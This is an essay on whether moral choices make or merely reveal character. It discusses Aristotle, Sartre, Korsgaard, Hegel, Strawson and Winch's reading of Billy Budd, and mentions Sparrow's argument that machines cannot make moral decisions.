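# Moral choices as making and revealing character, and what this means for AI that makes ethical decisions

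## Character, moral identity and two claims about moral choice

Moral character is a person's fairly lasting dispositions to notice, feel, choose and act in morally good or bad ways. Philosophers have asked since ancient Greece how people come to have the character they do. Much more recently, psychologists have asked how people work out what character someone else has. Some philosophers make the constitutive claim, that the moral choices a person has made are part of what made her who she is. Psychologists of moral judgment make the evidential claim, that observers treat moral choices as evidence of the chooser's character.

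The constitutive claim is about the chooser, so it could be true of a castaway whom nobody ever saw again. The evidential claim is that onlookers treat choices as evidence of character, which can be true even if they judge character badly, since people often rely on poor evidence.

Suppose Ana finds a wallet full of cash on an empty street, with the owner's address inside. She believes nobody is watching, and she returns it. In fact, a neighbour saw everything from his window. He will probably think better of her afterwards, as the evidential claim would lead us to expect, and probabilities can be used to quantify how much better he should think of her. If the constitutive claim is right, returning the wallet also changed Ana. She is now, to some small degree, a different person from the one she would have been had she kept the money, and this would be true even if the neighbour had not seen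 her.

### Praise, trust and responsibility

The neighbour's interest in Ana is partly practical, because he will go on living near her and may wonder whether to leave her a spare key. According to *Morality is Personal*, a chapter on the psychology of moral judgment, people judging a moral action are often trying to understand the other person's character more than to praise or condemn the action itself. They take behaviour as a signal of traits such as trustworthiness and compassion.

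Praise depends on character too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a very poor woman who sees someone drop a full purse and gives it back. Her poverty makes the act harder and therefore more admirable. She would earn no such extra credit if the act were hard because she was tempted to keep what isn't hers. So if Ana hesitates before returning the wallet, a virtue ethicist (someone who puts excellent traits of character at the foundation of ethics) will want to know why, since she might have been worried about the rent or she might have been greedy.

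Kevin Timpe, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, defines a moral trait as one its owner is responsible for, in the sense that she deserves praise, gratitude, blame or resentment for it. In one of his examples, Chester wants to molest children and would do so if he could get away with it, but he is afraid to because there is a police station across the street from the playground. Timpe thinks Chester deserves blame for being the kind of person he is, although he has done nothing that anyone could punish.

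The constitutive claim suggests how someone can deserve blame for what he is like, since a person who has lied for years has helped make himself a liar. This explanation fits Chester less well, because nothing in the story suggests that he chose his desire. Timpe also reports an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson that no such explanation can fully succeed. For Ana to be responsible for keeping the wallet, she would have to be responsible for the greed that led her to keep it. For that, she would have to be responsible for having been, earlier, the kind of person who would become greedy, and so on without end. Strawson concluded that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. The constitutive claim survives this argument because it requires only that choices partly form character, but it cannot alone supply the complete self-determination that Strawson thought responsibility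 requires. Timpe points out that the argument would defeat every moral theory that involves responsibility, including those with no special interest in character.

Both claims have counterparts in the debate about artificial intelligence. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argued that a moral dilemma is always a dilemma for a particular person. Deciding it may transform her sense of herself, he wrote, and her response can reveal her in a new light. She may take advice, but the decision and the responsibility for it remain hers. He therefore concluded that machines cannot make moral decisions in the sense that people do. His wording is a little weaker than the constitutive claim, since a person's *sense* of herself can change without her character changing.

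### What counts as character

The Greek word *charaktêr* first meant the mark on a coin, and later whatever distinguished one thing or person from another. English keeps that later meaning when people call an eccentric "quite a character". In philosophy, character means the qualities that make someone ethically admirable or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* traces this use to Aristotle's discussion of excellences of *êthos*. In this sense, Ana's character includes her attitude to other people's money but not her taste in hats, which is part of her personality.

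Aristotle held that an excellence of character is a state, the settled condition of someone who is well off in relation to her feelings and actions. He did not think a tendency to behave in a certain way was enough, and Plato had already given a reason. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is giving back what one has borrowed. Socrates answers that a just person would recognise that it is foolish to return a sword to a lender who has since gone mad. By the same reasoning, a tendency to return wallets would hardly define honesty.

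The behavioural account leaves out the agent's reasons. On the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person refrains from cheating because cheating would be dishonest. Someone who refrains because she fears detection, or because honesty is the best policy, does the same thing without having the virtue. Ana's belief that she is alone matters because it rules out fear of detection as her motive for returning the wallet, though it leaves other discreditable motives, such as the hope of a reward. An honest person also chooses honest friends where she can, brings up her children to be honest, and is not amused by certain stories about swindlers.

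On what Timpe calls the traditional view, character traits are robust, meaning that they appear across a wide range of situations. A girl who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers is not honest. Traits are also stable, meaning that they change only with time and effort. A soldier who has been courageous for years does not stop being courageous after one bad battle. The view also holds that virtues tend to come together, so that a person who has one is more likely to have others. Timpe considers this the most contentious part, and a bomber who is brave and self-controlled is an obvious difficulty for it.

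Situationists, who think that situations explain moral conduct better than broad character traits, deny that traits are robust or that virtues cluster. They accept that narrower traits, such as honesty with friends, can persist for years. The phrase "fairly lasting dispositions" is meant to suit both situationists and their opponents, since it leaves open how broad the dispositions are. It also allows for degrees. Most fairly virtuous people have blind spots, and someone kind in most situations may be less kind to strangers whose accent they dislike.

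### Two senses of moral identity

"Moral identity" has distinct philosophical and psychological senses. In the philosophical sense, it is who someone is morally. In *Moral Identity*, David Weissman holds that people acquire it, and denies that it is intrinsic, like height, or assigned by others, like a reputation. He thinks they acquire it by acting on their own needs and interests, by how they choose and behave when they have duties to others, by taking part in the life of their society, and by appraising themselves. Most of these are choices and actions, so Weissman's view is a version of the constitutive claim, though it depends on free will. If people lack free will, he writes, moral identity is only the product of their social roles and circumstances, "a mask one can't shed".

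Weissman also warns that the agent and her observers may disagree about who she is. Observers infer her intentions from what she does, while she remembers her motives, fits them to her values and tells a story that excuses her faults. He remarks that people usually think their own intentions are good, but that observers are less sure.

In psychology, moral identity usually has a narrower meaning, which is how central being moral is to a person's view of herself. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the moral identity scale. The psychologist Augusto Blasi proposed that it motivates conduct because people want to act consistently with how they see themselves. If Ana thinks of honesty as part of who she is, keeping the wallet would conflict with her view of herself.

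A person can have a strong moral identity in the psychologists' sense and a poor character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives an extreme example of a mistaken self-image, in which a man convinced he is Napoleon may count being an emperor among the properties that define him, though he has never been one. Ana may sincerely regard honesty as central to who she is and still pocket the cash. The constitutive claim is about what she is like, and her opinion of herself is at most one part of that.

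### The same individual and the same kind of person

When people say that a choice "made her a different person", they mean that she became a different kind of person, not that someone else took her place. Philosophers mark this difference by distinguishing numerical from qualitative identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another. It is numerically identical throughout, because there is only one poker, but not qualitatively identical, because the cold poker does not exactly resemble the hot one. A looser standard is more useful for persons. In the sense that matters here, someone remains qualitatively the same if she remains the same kind of person.

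If we ask whether Ana still exists after an accident, we are asking about numerical identity. If we ask whether she is still the person she was, we assume that she exists and are asking whether she has changed in some important way. The constitutive claim is normally about this kind of change. It says that Ana, who is the same individual either way, will be a somewhat different sort of person depending on whether she returns the wallet or keeps it.

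The word "normally" is there because many philosophers think that a person's survival consists in psychological continuity, which means, roughly, that a later person inherits the beliefs, memories and preferences of an earlier one. On this view, a change of character affects what keeps someone in existence. But one decision about a wallet leaves nearly all of Ana's beliefs, memories and preferences in place, so even these philosophers have no reason to think that it replaces her. Ordinary blame depends on her still being the same person, since it assumes that the woman the owner confronts on Tuesday is the one who kept his money on Monday.

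### Judging the act and judging the agent

People who agree on whether it was wrong to keep a lost wallet may disagree about what sort of person would keep it. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2014) argued that psychologists had concentrated on whether acts are wrong, much as moral philosophers had concentrated on consequences and duties. They proposed studying person-centred moral judgment, in which people judge what kind of person someone is. They cited evidence that judgments of acts can differ from judgments of character. In their view, some transgressions provoke especially strong reactions without being unusually wrong in themselves, because observers think they reveal a lot about the person who committed them.

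According to Uhlmann and Zhu, people judging an act are more likely to focus on how much harm it caused, while people judging a person are more likely to focus on whether the behaviour reflects desirable traits or a lack of them. Suppose the wallet had held three coins and a blind man's bus pass. Keeping it would have done less financial damage than keeping a banker's thousand, but the neighbour might well have thought worse of Ana for it.

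Judging the agent also takes more evidence than judging the act. If the neighbour knows that the wallet was not Ana's and that she kept it, he knows most of what he needs to call the act wrong. To call her dishonest, he has to make assumptions about her reasons and about what she does on other days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "reckless" to attribute a virtue to someone on the strength of a single action, or even a series of similar actions, especially without knowing her reasons, because a virtue involves so many kinds of choice and feeling. So the evidential claim may describe a habit that people would do well to restrain.

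### The difficulty of holding both claims

Suppose that Ana returns the wallet and the neighbour correctly takes this as a sign of her honesty. Her honesty must then have helped produce the choice, so she was already honest before she picked the wallet up, and the choice did not make her so. Now suppose instead that the choice made her honest. Then it was still unsettled whether she was honest when she picked the wallet up, and there was no honesty yet for the neighbour to discover.

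Outside ethics, showing and making are usually easy to tell apart. A sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in water, and dissolving shows its solubility without adding to it. Matching fingerprints can be good evidence that the accused and the burglar are the same man, but they don't make him the same man. A wedding vow, by contrast, makes two people married and doesn't show that they were married already. Someone who accepts both claims about moral choice seems to be saying that Ana's decision both shows her character, as dissolving shows solubility, and makes it, as a vow makes a marriage.

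The theologian Oliver O'Donovan considered a closely related problem, how acts relate to agents, and thought it exceptionally difficult. Matthew Lee Anderson summarises his view in Mere Orthodoxy's *The Moral Subject*. O'Donovan set two conditions for any account of the relation. Character must not reduce to a function of a person's acts, yet her acts must disclose her character, which becomes known only through them. He defended the first condition by observing that talkativeness may amount to a series of talkative acts, but that maturity or even temper does not break down so easily. His view fits the evidential claim better than the constitutive one, and on Anderson's reading acts do not define character at all. But O'Donovan also held that a person deciding what to do should leave her character out of her deliberations, because her story has not ended and her character is not yet fixed.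 The question is therefore still open for Ana when she finds the wallet, although the neighbour, looking back, thinks he sees what she was like all along.

There are three main answers to the difficulty. The first is that a person's past choices form the character that her present choices reveal. The second is that a deed is part of a person's character as well as a symptom of it. The third is that the chooser learns who she is by choosing, so Ana's decision reveals her character to her as well as to the neighbour.

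## How choices could make a person: Aristotle, Sartre, Korsgaard and Hegel

Philosophers who accept the constitutive claim disagree about whether choices make a settled habit of feeling and choosing, a unified agent, or the whole of what a person is. An argument for one of these may not support the others.

### Aristotle on habit

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, contrasted the virtues with natural powers such as sight. People do not get their sight by seeing often; they have it first and use it afterwards. With virtues, as with crafts, practice comes first. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. He also thought that habit cannot change what a thing does by nature, since nobody could train a stone to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. His argument runs roughly as follows:

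1. People are by nature capable of becoming just or unjust, but by nature they are neither.
2. As with a craft, they acquire the good or the bad condition by practising well or badly.
3. So people who keep acting justly become just, and people who keep cheating become unjust.

The acts form a state of character, which then leads to more acts of the same kind. Past choices could therefore form the character that present choices reveal. Aristotle compared this to physical strength. People become strong by eating a lot and exercising hard, and strong people are best able to do both. In the same way, abstaining from pleasures makes people temperate, and temperate people find it easiest to abstain.

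Aristotle noticed a difficulty in the idea that people become just by doing just acts. Someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar. He answered that a person can write a grammatical sentence without knowing grammar, by luck or because somebody told her what to write. Acting justly requires even more than grammar does. To act as a just person acts, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. A beginner can do what a just person would do without meeting these conditions. If Ana stole a sweet when she was six and her mother marched her back to the shop to return it, returning it was just, but Ana didn't choose to do it for its own sake.

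This removes the contradiction but does not explain how a child comes to care about honesty for its own sake. If she returns sweets to avoid a scolding, repetition might only make her better at avoiding scoldings. Aristotle's remarks on pleasure and pain partly explain the change. He agreed with Plato that a good upbringing teaches children to enjoy and dislike the right things, and he treated the pleasure or pain that follows an act as a sign of the person's character. Someone who abstains from a pleasure but resents it is still self-indulgent. So if grown-up Ana returns the wallet and is annoyed about it all evening, her training is incomplete.

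In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considered the excuse that a careless man is just the kind of man who takes no care. He replied that people become careless by living carelessly, unjust by cheating, and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking. He thought only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know that acts form character, and that anyone who knows this and cheats anyway becomes unjust voluntarily. But he cannot necessarily stop being unjust when he wants to. A man who falls ill because he ignored his doctors cannot recover by wishing to, and someone who has thrown a stone cannot get it back, although it was up to him whether to throw it.

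A harder objection is that everyone pursues what seems good to them, and that this depends on their character. Aristotle replied that if a man is somehow responsible for his character, he is also somehow responsible for how things seem to him. If he is not, then good people deserve no more credit for their virtue than bad people deserve blame for their vice. This reply works against anyone who wants to praise virtue while excusing vice, but not against someone willing to give up both praise and blame, as Galen Strawson is.

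Aristotle claimed only that we are "somehow partly responsible" for our states of character. He thought we control our acts from beginning to end but control only the beginning of a state, because it develops gradually and unnoticeably, like an illness. Scholars disagree about how much responsibility he had in mind. Ott, in *Aristotle and Plato on Character*, reports that several commentators have denied that Aristotle held people fully responsible for their characters, partly because they found that position absurd. Ott thinks Aristotle's chapter makes sense as a reply to what Plato wrote about vicious character in the *Laws*. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nichomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, points out that Aristotle had no expression for moral responsibility, and she reads iii 1-5 as mainly about actions. On her reading, people are responsible for the nobility or baseness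 of what they do because their character is among its causes, typically through choice.

The word "partly" also matters because a person's character begins to form before she has made any choices. Aristotle wrote that the habits people form from their youth make all the difference, but he also held that children do not choose, since choice in his sense follows deliberation. His argument therefore gives stronger support to the view that acts make character than to the view that choices do. Ana's mother deserves much of the credit for how Ana's character formed in her early years.

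### Sartre and the student

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, denied that anyone has a character before acting. A craftsman who makes a paper-knife already has an idea of what it is and what it is for, so the knife has an essence before it exists. Sartre thought that human beings could have an essence in advance only if God had conceived them in a similar way. He argued:

1. Human beings could have an essence before they existed only if some maker had conceived them.
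2. There is no such maker.
3. So a person exists first, and afterwards becomes whatever she makes of herself.

One objection to Sartre is that heredity could give people a nature without any maker. He accepted that it gives them temperaments, such as nervousness, but he held that nervousness is not cowardice, because a temperament is not an action and people become cowards by giving way. This defence does not depend on atheism, and Sartre ended the lecture by saying that God's existence would make no difference to his view.

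For Sartre, choices make the whole person. He called a man the sum of his actions, and he saw no reason to credit Racine with the ability to write one more tragedy when Racine did not write it. This is a much stronger claim than Aristotle's. In Aristotle's account, years of cheating produce a state that helps explain the next fraud. Sartre thought that no such state could explain or excuse what a person does, and that a coward can always give up cowardice.

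Sartre's main example is a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's father was quarrelling with his mother and inclined to collaborate. The Germans had killed his elder brother in the offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him. He could try to reach England and join the Free French, or he could stay with his mother, who lived only for him. If he stayed, he would certainly help her. If he left, he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp, or end up filling in forms in an office. He could not decide by following the Christian teaching to love his neighbour, because it applied both to his mother and to the people fighting. Kant's rule never to treat people merely as means did not settle it either, because each choice risked treating somebody that way.

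The student then proposed to follow his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough. Sartre objected that he could establish how strong his love was only by staying, so citing it as his reason to stay would be circular. Choosing an adviser would not let him avoid the decision either, since he would know when he picked a priest that one in the resistance and one who collaborated would give different advice. Sartre answered, "You are free, therefore choose".

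This case appeals to people who think that choices make a person. If the student stays, he becomes a son who gave up the war for his mother, and on Sartre's account there was no fact about his love beforehand that he could have looked up. But feelings could be hard to measure and still exist before anyone acts on them. The student may have loved his mother a great deal and left anyway. Peter Winch thought that a person facing such a decision may discover something about himself, which would make little sense if there were nothing to discover.

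Critics also said that Sartre's chooser has no grounds for choosing, so the choice is a whim. Sartre replied that the student cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing would also be a choice, and that he chooses in a real situation that involves other people. He compared moral choice to painting. A painter has no rule set in advance for what picture to make, but nobody calls the finished picture irresponsible for that reason.

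The comparison only partly works. A painter can look at a half-finished canvas and see that a colour is wrong because she has trained her eye for years. Someone with no character would have nothing comparable to go on. The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a related objection to the example of the student. If the student's choice created the claims on him, he could end the dilemma by declaring that his mother had no claim. He cannot do that, because he already cares about her and about France. Sartre nearly conceded some of this when he said that a conscious decision to marry or join a party usually reflects "a prior and more spontaneous decision". The prior decision may give ordinary choices a basis, but it then needs grounds of its own.

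Sartre also said that a man cannot be spiritual, wicked or jealous unless others recognise him as such. If that is right, a castaway could not become wicked while alone. This part of the lecture is in tension with the claim that a person is nothing except what he makes of himself.

### Korsgaard and the unified agent

The student had trouble choosing because two ways of living attracted him. Christine Korsgaard thinks something similar is true of everyone, because people have many desires but must act as one person. In *Self-constitution* (2009), she treats agency and identity as things that people achieve by acting.

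She had set out the central idea earlier, in an article on two philosophers who otherwise have little in common. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, distinguished an action that comes from a person from a movement that comes from some force working on her or in her. A sneeze is a force of the second sort, and so is greed if it simply moves Ana's hand towards the cash. Plato had compared the soul to a city. When a soldier shoots a foreigner on his own initiative, his country has not gone to war, because a country acts only when its officials decide according to its constitution. Korsgaard thinks that a person needs a constitution too:

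1. A movement is a person's own action only if it comes from her as a whole, and not just from some force in her.
2. She is a whole, in this sense, only so far as she governs her desires by a principle.
3. She governs her desires by a principle only by deliberating and choosing in accordance with it.
4. So by choosing in accordance with a principle she makes herself into an agent.

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), a critical notice of the book, summarises its thesis as the claim that to act is to constitute oneself as the cause of an end. Someone who followed their strongest impulse from minute to minute would not be doing this, because there would be only a series of impulses in one body and no person who decided on the behaviour.

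The principles she has in mind are Kant's. The hypothetical imperative requires a person to take the means to her ends, and the categorical imperative requires her to act only on principles that she could will as universal laws. Korsgaard calls them constitutive standards, meaning that a thing must meet them to some extent to be the kind of thing it is. For example, a building that kept out no wind or rain at all would not be a house, even a bad one. Korsgaard (2019), in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, adds that an agent, unlike a house, makes herself into an agent, and into the particular agent she is, by conforming to Kant's two principles. She thinks that Aristotle's virtues may be standards that people must meet to be agents, but that people do not make themselves agents by meeting them, and that Aristotle therefore cannot explain moral responsibility.

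It seems that Ana must exist before she can constitute herself, but if she already exists, she has no need to. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution. She replies by comparing a person to a giraffe, a comparison that Chappell (2010) discusses in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*. A giraffe maintains itself as a giraffe by eating leaves and turning them into its own tissue. It doesn't exist first and start doing this later, because being a giraffe consists in doing it. Being an agent is likewise an activity that never ends. As *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* explains, the theory holds that no agent is already complete before choosing well or badly.

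The reply is a good one if we distinguish the individual from the agent. Ana existed as a baby, long before she could govern anything by a principle, so her choices did not create her as an individual, but they gradually made her an agent. The giraffe example does not explain how this activity starts, and for that Korsgaard seems to need something like Aristotle's account of upbringing.

A further problem is that wicked people appear to act. If a movement counts as an action only when it follows the categorical imperative, it is hard to see how anyone can act against it. Korsgaard replies that a bad action is a defective action, as a leaky house is a defective house, so Ana does act if she keeps the wallet, but her action does less to unify her as a person. Many people will doubt this, because a swindler who has planned carefully for years may be more unified than a kind man who cannot make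 up his mind.

David Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but has no interest in constituting himself. The shmagent is told that his movements do not count as actions, and he replies that people may classify him however they like. A chess player has reason to protect her king only if she has a reason to play chess, and Enoch thinks that people similarly need a reason to be agents.

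The usual answer is that the shmagent defeats himself, because someone who asks for a reason and weighs the answer is already doing what agents do, and nobody can give up agency the way they can give up chess. The philosopher Olof Leffler thinks this answer can be defended against the original objection, but argues that newer versions of the objection remain a significant problem. Another possible reply is that Ana needs no reason to be an agent because she already is one, and that the nature of agency might still give her reasons for acting.

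This dispute matters a great deal for Korsgaard's ethics, which is supposed to show that moral requirements bind everyone, but less for the constitutive claim. Even if the shmagent is right that nothing obliges him to be unified, people who act on principles may still unify themselves by doing so.

### Hegel on faces and deeds

G. W. F. Hegel argued that a man's reality lies in what he does. He made the argument in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) while criticising physiognomy, the supposed science of reading character from faces, which the Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater had popularised in the 1770s. Hegel borrowed an example from the physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, in which someone tells a man that he behaves honestly, but that his face shows he is forcing himself and is a rogue at heart. Lichtenberg thought that any decent fellow would respond with a box on the ear. Hegel approved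 of this response because he thought the physiognomist was wrong to look for a man's reality in his face.

1. A disposition that never leads to any conduct is only a supposed possibility, and an observer can suppose whatever he likes.
2. A deed is something definite. It is a theft, say, or a kindness, and other people can recognise it as one.
3. So what a person actually is lies in her deeds, and not in an interior that the deeds merely indicate.

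Hegel can accept that people have thoughts and intentions, but he claims that people make these definite by carrying them out. Before Ana finds the wallet, her belief that she is honest is an opinion about what she would do. On this view, returning it is an honest act that is part of her character, in the way that a kick is part of a football game. Because the act is also a sign of her character, it can both make and show what she is.

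People's deeds also go wrong for reasons that seem unrelated to their character. A nurse may give a patient poison that somebody else has put in a medicine bottle. Hegel later addressed such cases in *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*, where he held that people are responsible for what they knowingly did. Oedipus killed a man at a crossroads, but he should not be accused of parricide, because he did not know that the man was his father. So the deed a person is responsible for is defined partly by what she knew and intended, and an observer cannot identify it from her movements alone.

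Chester, the man who would molest children if there were no police station nearby, is a more serious problem for both Hegel and Sartre. If a person is only what he does, Chester seems to lack the vice that most people would see in him. A Hegelian could say that when Chester looks at the police station and walks on, he does something different from a man who walks on because he isn't interested. That helps, but it brings Chester's desire back in as part of the description of what he did. If he lived on an island without children, he would never have anything to hold back from, but he would still have a vicious disposition on the ordinary understanding of character, which includes what people notice and feel as well as what they do. Hegel was right to distrust claims about an inner life that no conduct could confirm or refute, but it doesn't follow that people have no inner life.

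### Strawson's regress and partial self-making

Even if all these objections can be answered, Galen Strawson would still deny that anyone is the ultimate source of her own character. His regress argument casts doubt on self-making as well as on Ana's responsibility for her greed. Someone who deliberately chose what to be like would have to choose on the basis of principles or preferences she already had, and she would have had to choose those too. Nobody has made infinitely many such choices, so everyone starts with some principles or preferences she did not choose.

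Agnes Callard's *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) adapts Strawson's argument into a dilemma about values. Suppose Ana was stingy and set out to become generous. If her generosity followed from values she already had, she only worked out the implications of who she was. If it had no rational connection to those values, she did not bring it about.

Callard's solution is that the earlier person can take her standards from the later one. Ana gives money awkwardly, suspects that she is doing it wrong, and tries again, guided by an imperfect idea of what a generous person would see in giving. Her present efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the generous person she is trying to become. Callard insists that this involves no backward causation. Ana's present desires can cause her later ones in the ordinary way, and her future self is needed only as the standard for what counts as getting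 it right.

This explains how someone can acquire a new value. But it does not stop the regress, since we can still ask why Ana wanted to be generous when her equally stingy brother did not. Callard grants that parents, teachers and lovers help people change, and some people have better ones than others.

Korsgaard gives up ultimate responsibility. She writes that her account would not justify an omnipotent God in damning a bad person for ever, because that would depend on how the person had come to follow her principles, and she does not regard this as a loss. Aristotle claimed only partial responsibility. The regress is most damaging to Sartre, who admitted that man did not create himself but still held him entirely responsible for what he is.

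People can still partly make their own characters. Suppose twin sisters are much alike at twenty. The first joins a firm where everybody pads their expenses, and after some hesitation she does it too. The second turns down a similar job because she dislikes the look of it. At forty, the first cheats without thinking and the second would be ashamed to. The regress shows that the chain of causes began outside the sisters, and earlier causes may fully explain why each chose as she did at twenty. But those choices are still among the causes of what the sisters are like at forty.

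Responsibility requires more than making a difference. A river cuts the bed in which it later flows, but nobody blames it for flooding. Aristotle adds the condition that the person who becomes unjust by cheating knows that cheating has this effect. If the first sister could see what she was turning into and could have acted on that knowledge, her character is, in a reasonable sense, partly her own work. Strawson would say this falls short of what blame requires, and he may be right about the kind of blame that would justify eternal punishment.

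### Ana, and a man who acts out of character

The four accounts differ on how far returning the wallet makes Ana who she is. For Aristotle, returning one wallet changes her very little. It exercises her honesty if she is already honest, and is one more lesson if she is still learning. Whether a single good deed makes the next one more likely is a question for experiment. For Korsgaard, the effect depends on the principle Ana acted on. If she returned the wallet because it belonged to somebody else, the same principle covers any later wallets and unifies her as a person over time. If she returned it because the owner's photograph charmed her, the act did much less to make her a particular person.

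For Hegel and Sartre, a single deed matters more, because it is directly part of what Ana is. But Sartre also said that no particular action commits a person altogether. His account doesn't guarantee that she will be honest tomorrow, so it fits poorly with the idea that character is fairly lasting.

In another case, for thirty years Marek has kept every wallet he found. One evening he finds another and takes it straight to the owner. Aristotle could say that Marek did a just act without being just, perhaps because a friend told him to. It would be harder for him to say that Marek became just that evening, because he thought an unjust man does not stop being unjust by wishing to. In his discussion of courage, Aristotle also said that sudden acts reveal a person's state better than planned ones, because there is no time for calculation. If Marek returned the wallet immediately, unprompted and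 with nothing to gain, his dishonesty was probably less settled than thirty years of it suggested.

Sartre can easily explain Marek's honest act, because on his view Marek was always free to do it. But people who have behaved one way for thirty years usually go on behaving that way, and Sartre gives us no reason to expect this. On Korsgaard's account, the honest act may leave Marek more divided than he was before. He has acted on a principle that condemns most of his life, and unless he keeps acting on it, he will have conflicting principles about how to treat other people's money.

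For Hegel, Marek is what all his actions together amount to, and they now include one return among many thefts. But what kind of act that return was may still be partly unsettled. Robert Pippin reads Hegel as holding that a person's intention is not fully settled until she has carried it out, and that she may learn what it was from what she went on to do. On this reading, Marek's return of the wallet was the start of a reform if he returns the next one too, and only an isolated act if he keeps it.

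## Moral decisions as personal: Winch, Gaita and Williams

The philosophers Peter Winch, Raimond Gaita and Bernard Williams all thought that some moral decisions belong to one person in a way that calculations do not. If Ana is struggling with her tax return, she can hand her papers to an accountant, and any competent accountant will reach the same figure. If she is struggling with whether to move her sick father into a nursing home, a friend can help her think about it, but it would be strange for the friend to go away and work out the answer for her. The three philosophers had different reasons for their view, some better than others.

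### Captain Vere and Billy Budd

Winch took his example from Herman Melville's short novel *Billy Budd*. As *Innocent Before God* (2006) recounts, the story is set in 1797, when Britain is at war with France and two mutinies have shaken its navy. Billy is a young sailor whose only flaw is a stammer. Everyone on his ship loves him except the master-at-arms, John Claggart, who falsely accuses him of inciting mutiny. When Captain Vere calls on Billy to answer the charge, Billy is too outraged to speak. He strikes Claggart and kills him.

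Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God, but naval law prescribes death for a sailor who kills his superior. He convenes a court of officers, reminds them that they owe allegiance to the king and not to nature, and persuades them to convict Billy, who is hanged the next morning.

Winch thought that Vere had moral reasons on both sides, since Vere had sworn to uphold the law but also owed justice to an innocent man. When Winch imagined himself in Vere's place, he concluded that he could not have condemned Billy. He meant that it would have been morally impossible for him, not that he would have lacked the nerve. Yet he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. Vaughan (2025) points out in *Moral Particulars in Literature* that Winch appealed only to considerations that Vere himself had weighed.

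This conflicts with universalizability, the thesis that what is right for one person is right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Winch was attacking a version by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that anyone who judges an act right for himself implicitly judges it right for everyone whose nature and circumstances do not differ from his own in important respects. Winch's argument runs roughly as follows:

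1. Winch accepts the facts and the moral considerations that Vere accepted.
2. He finds that it would nevertheless have been wrong for him to condemn Billy.
3. This gives him no reason to say that Vere was wrong to do so.
4. So the same act in the same situation can be right for one person and wrong for another.

*Values, Reasons and Perspectives* (Thomas, 1997) quotes Winch as writing of two such people that "it can be that both are correct". Winch limited the claim to people's judgments about what they themselves should do.

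A defender of universalizability can object to the move from step 3 to step 4 by comparing the case to accounting. If two honest accountants reach different figures, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. But the accountants agree on what would count as finding the mistake and can recheck the sums until they find it, whereas Vere and Winch could still disagree however many times they went through the case.

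Another objection is that Sidgwick allowed for differences in people's natures, so universalizability permits Winch and Vere to reach different verdicts if their characters differ. Winch answered that the thesis would then be idle, because Vere discovers the relevant fact about his nature only by deciding and so can't consult it beforehand. Some universalists, following the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, accept that the agent's character can be relevant but deny that this undermines the thesis. A principle can indeed be true without helping anyone decide, but if they count every difference in character as relevant, the principle no longer rules out much.

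Thomas finds the case true to moral experience, but he still wants to hold that people can know moral truths and that moral reasons are impartial. He therefore distinguishes the values in a situation, on which two people may agree, from what each person has most reason to do from their own standpoint.

Winch accepted that deciding is how Vere finds out what he ought to do. But he thought Vere learns something about himself, not what any captain ought to do. Vere can express what he learns only in moral language. If Ana learns on a ladder that she is afraid of heights, she also learns something about herself, but she can report it without words like "must" and "ought".

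Winch therefore partly agrees with Sartre. Hertzberg's *Peter Winch* describes how Winch adopted Sartre's remark that the chips are already down when a person starts to deliberate, because what strikes her as a reason depends on who she is. Winch even said that an agent *is* her perspective. But he thought Sartre was badly wrong to trace that perspective back to a choice. Winch held that the ways a person can see a situation depend on a language that no individual invented.

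### Kolenda, Alweiss and the ship's surgeon

Kolenda (1975), in *Moral Conflicts and Universalizability*, argued that Vere's decision has moral content only if Vere regarded it as correct for any other captain too. Melville's text supports him. Vere tells his officers what men in their position owe the king, and he never suggests that his conclusion applies only to himself. Winch could reply that Vere may have been right about what he himself should do and wrong about other captains. But this would mean that Vere misunderstood why his own act was right, which is awkward for Winch, who wanted to respect Vere's judgment.

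Duties that come with a role are especially hard to treat as personal. Maclean (1984), in *What Morality is*, mentions Captain Oates, who sacrificed his life on Scott's Antarctic expedition. Everyone who joined the expedition apparently had to declare that they were ready to make that sacrifice in such circumstances. If so, Oates's companions had accepted the same commitment, even though his decision looks as personal as any could be.

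Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, argued that people face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to answer a moral problem, and that Winch's examples therefore do not show that moral issues have a force independent of theory. She also held that Vere's clash between a moral duty and a political one is not a moral dilemma. Reid (2019), in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere*, replied that Winch chose Vere precisely because he has both a private conscience and a public office. Even if we call one of the duties political, Vere still has to decide what he ought to do.

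The philosopher David Wiggins raised a different objection, that Winch had overlooked Melville's idea that war makes men like Vere selectively but dangerously mad. In the story, Vere announces that Billy must hang before the court has even met. The ship's surgeon wonders whether the captain has lost his mind, and thinks the case should wait for the admiral. If the surgeon is right, Vere missed an option that any captain in his position should have seen, and Winch's argument needs a better example, in which the captain has no admiral to consult.

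### Moral incapacity

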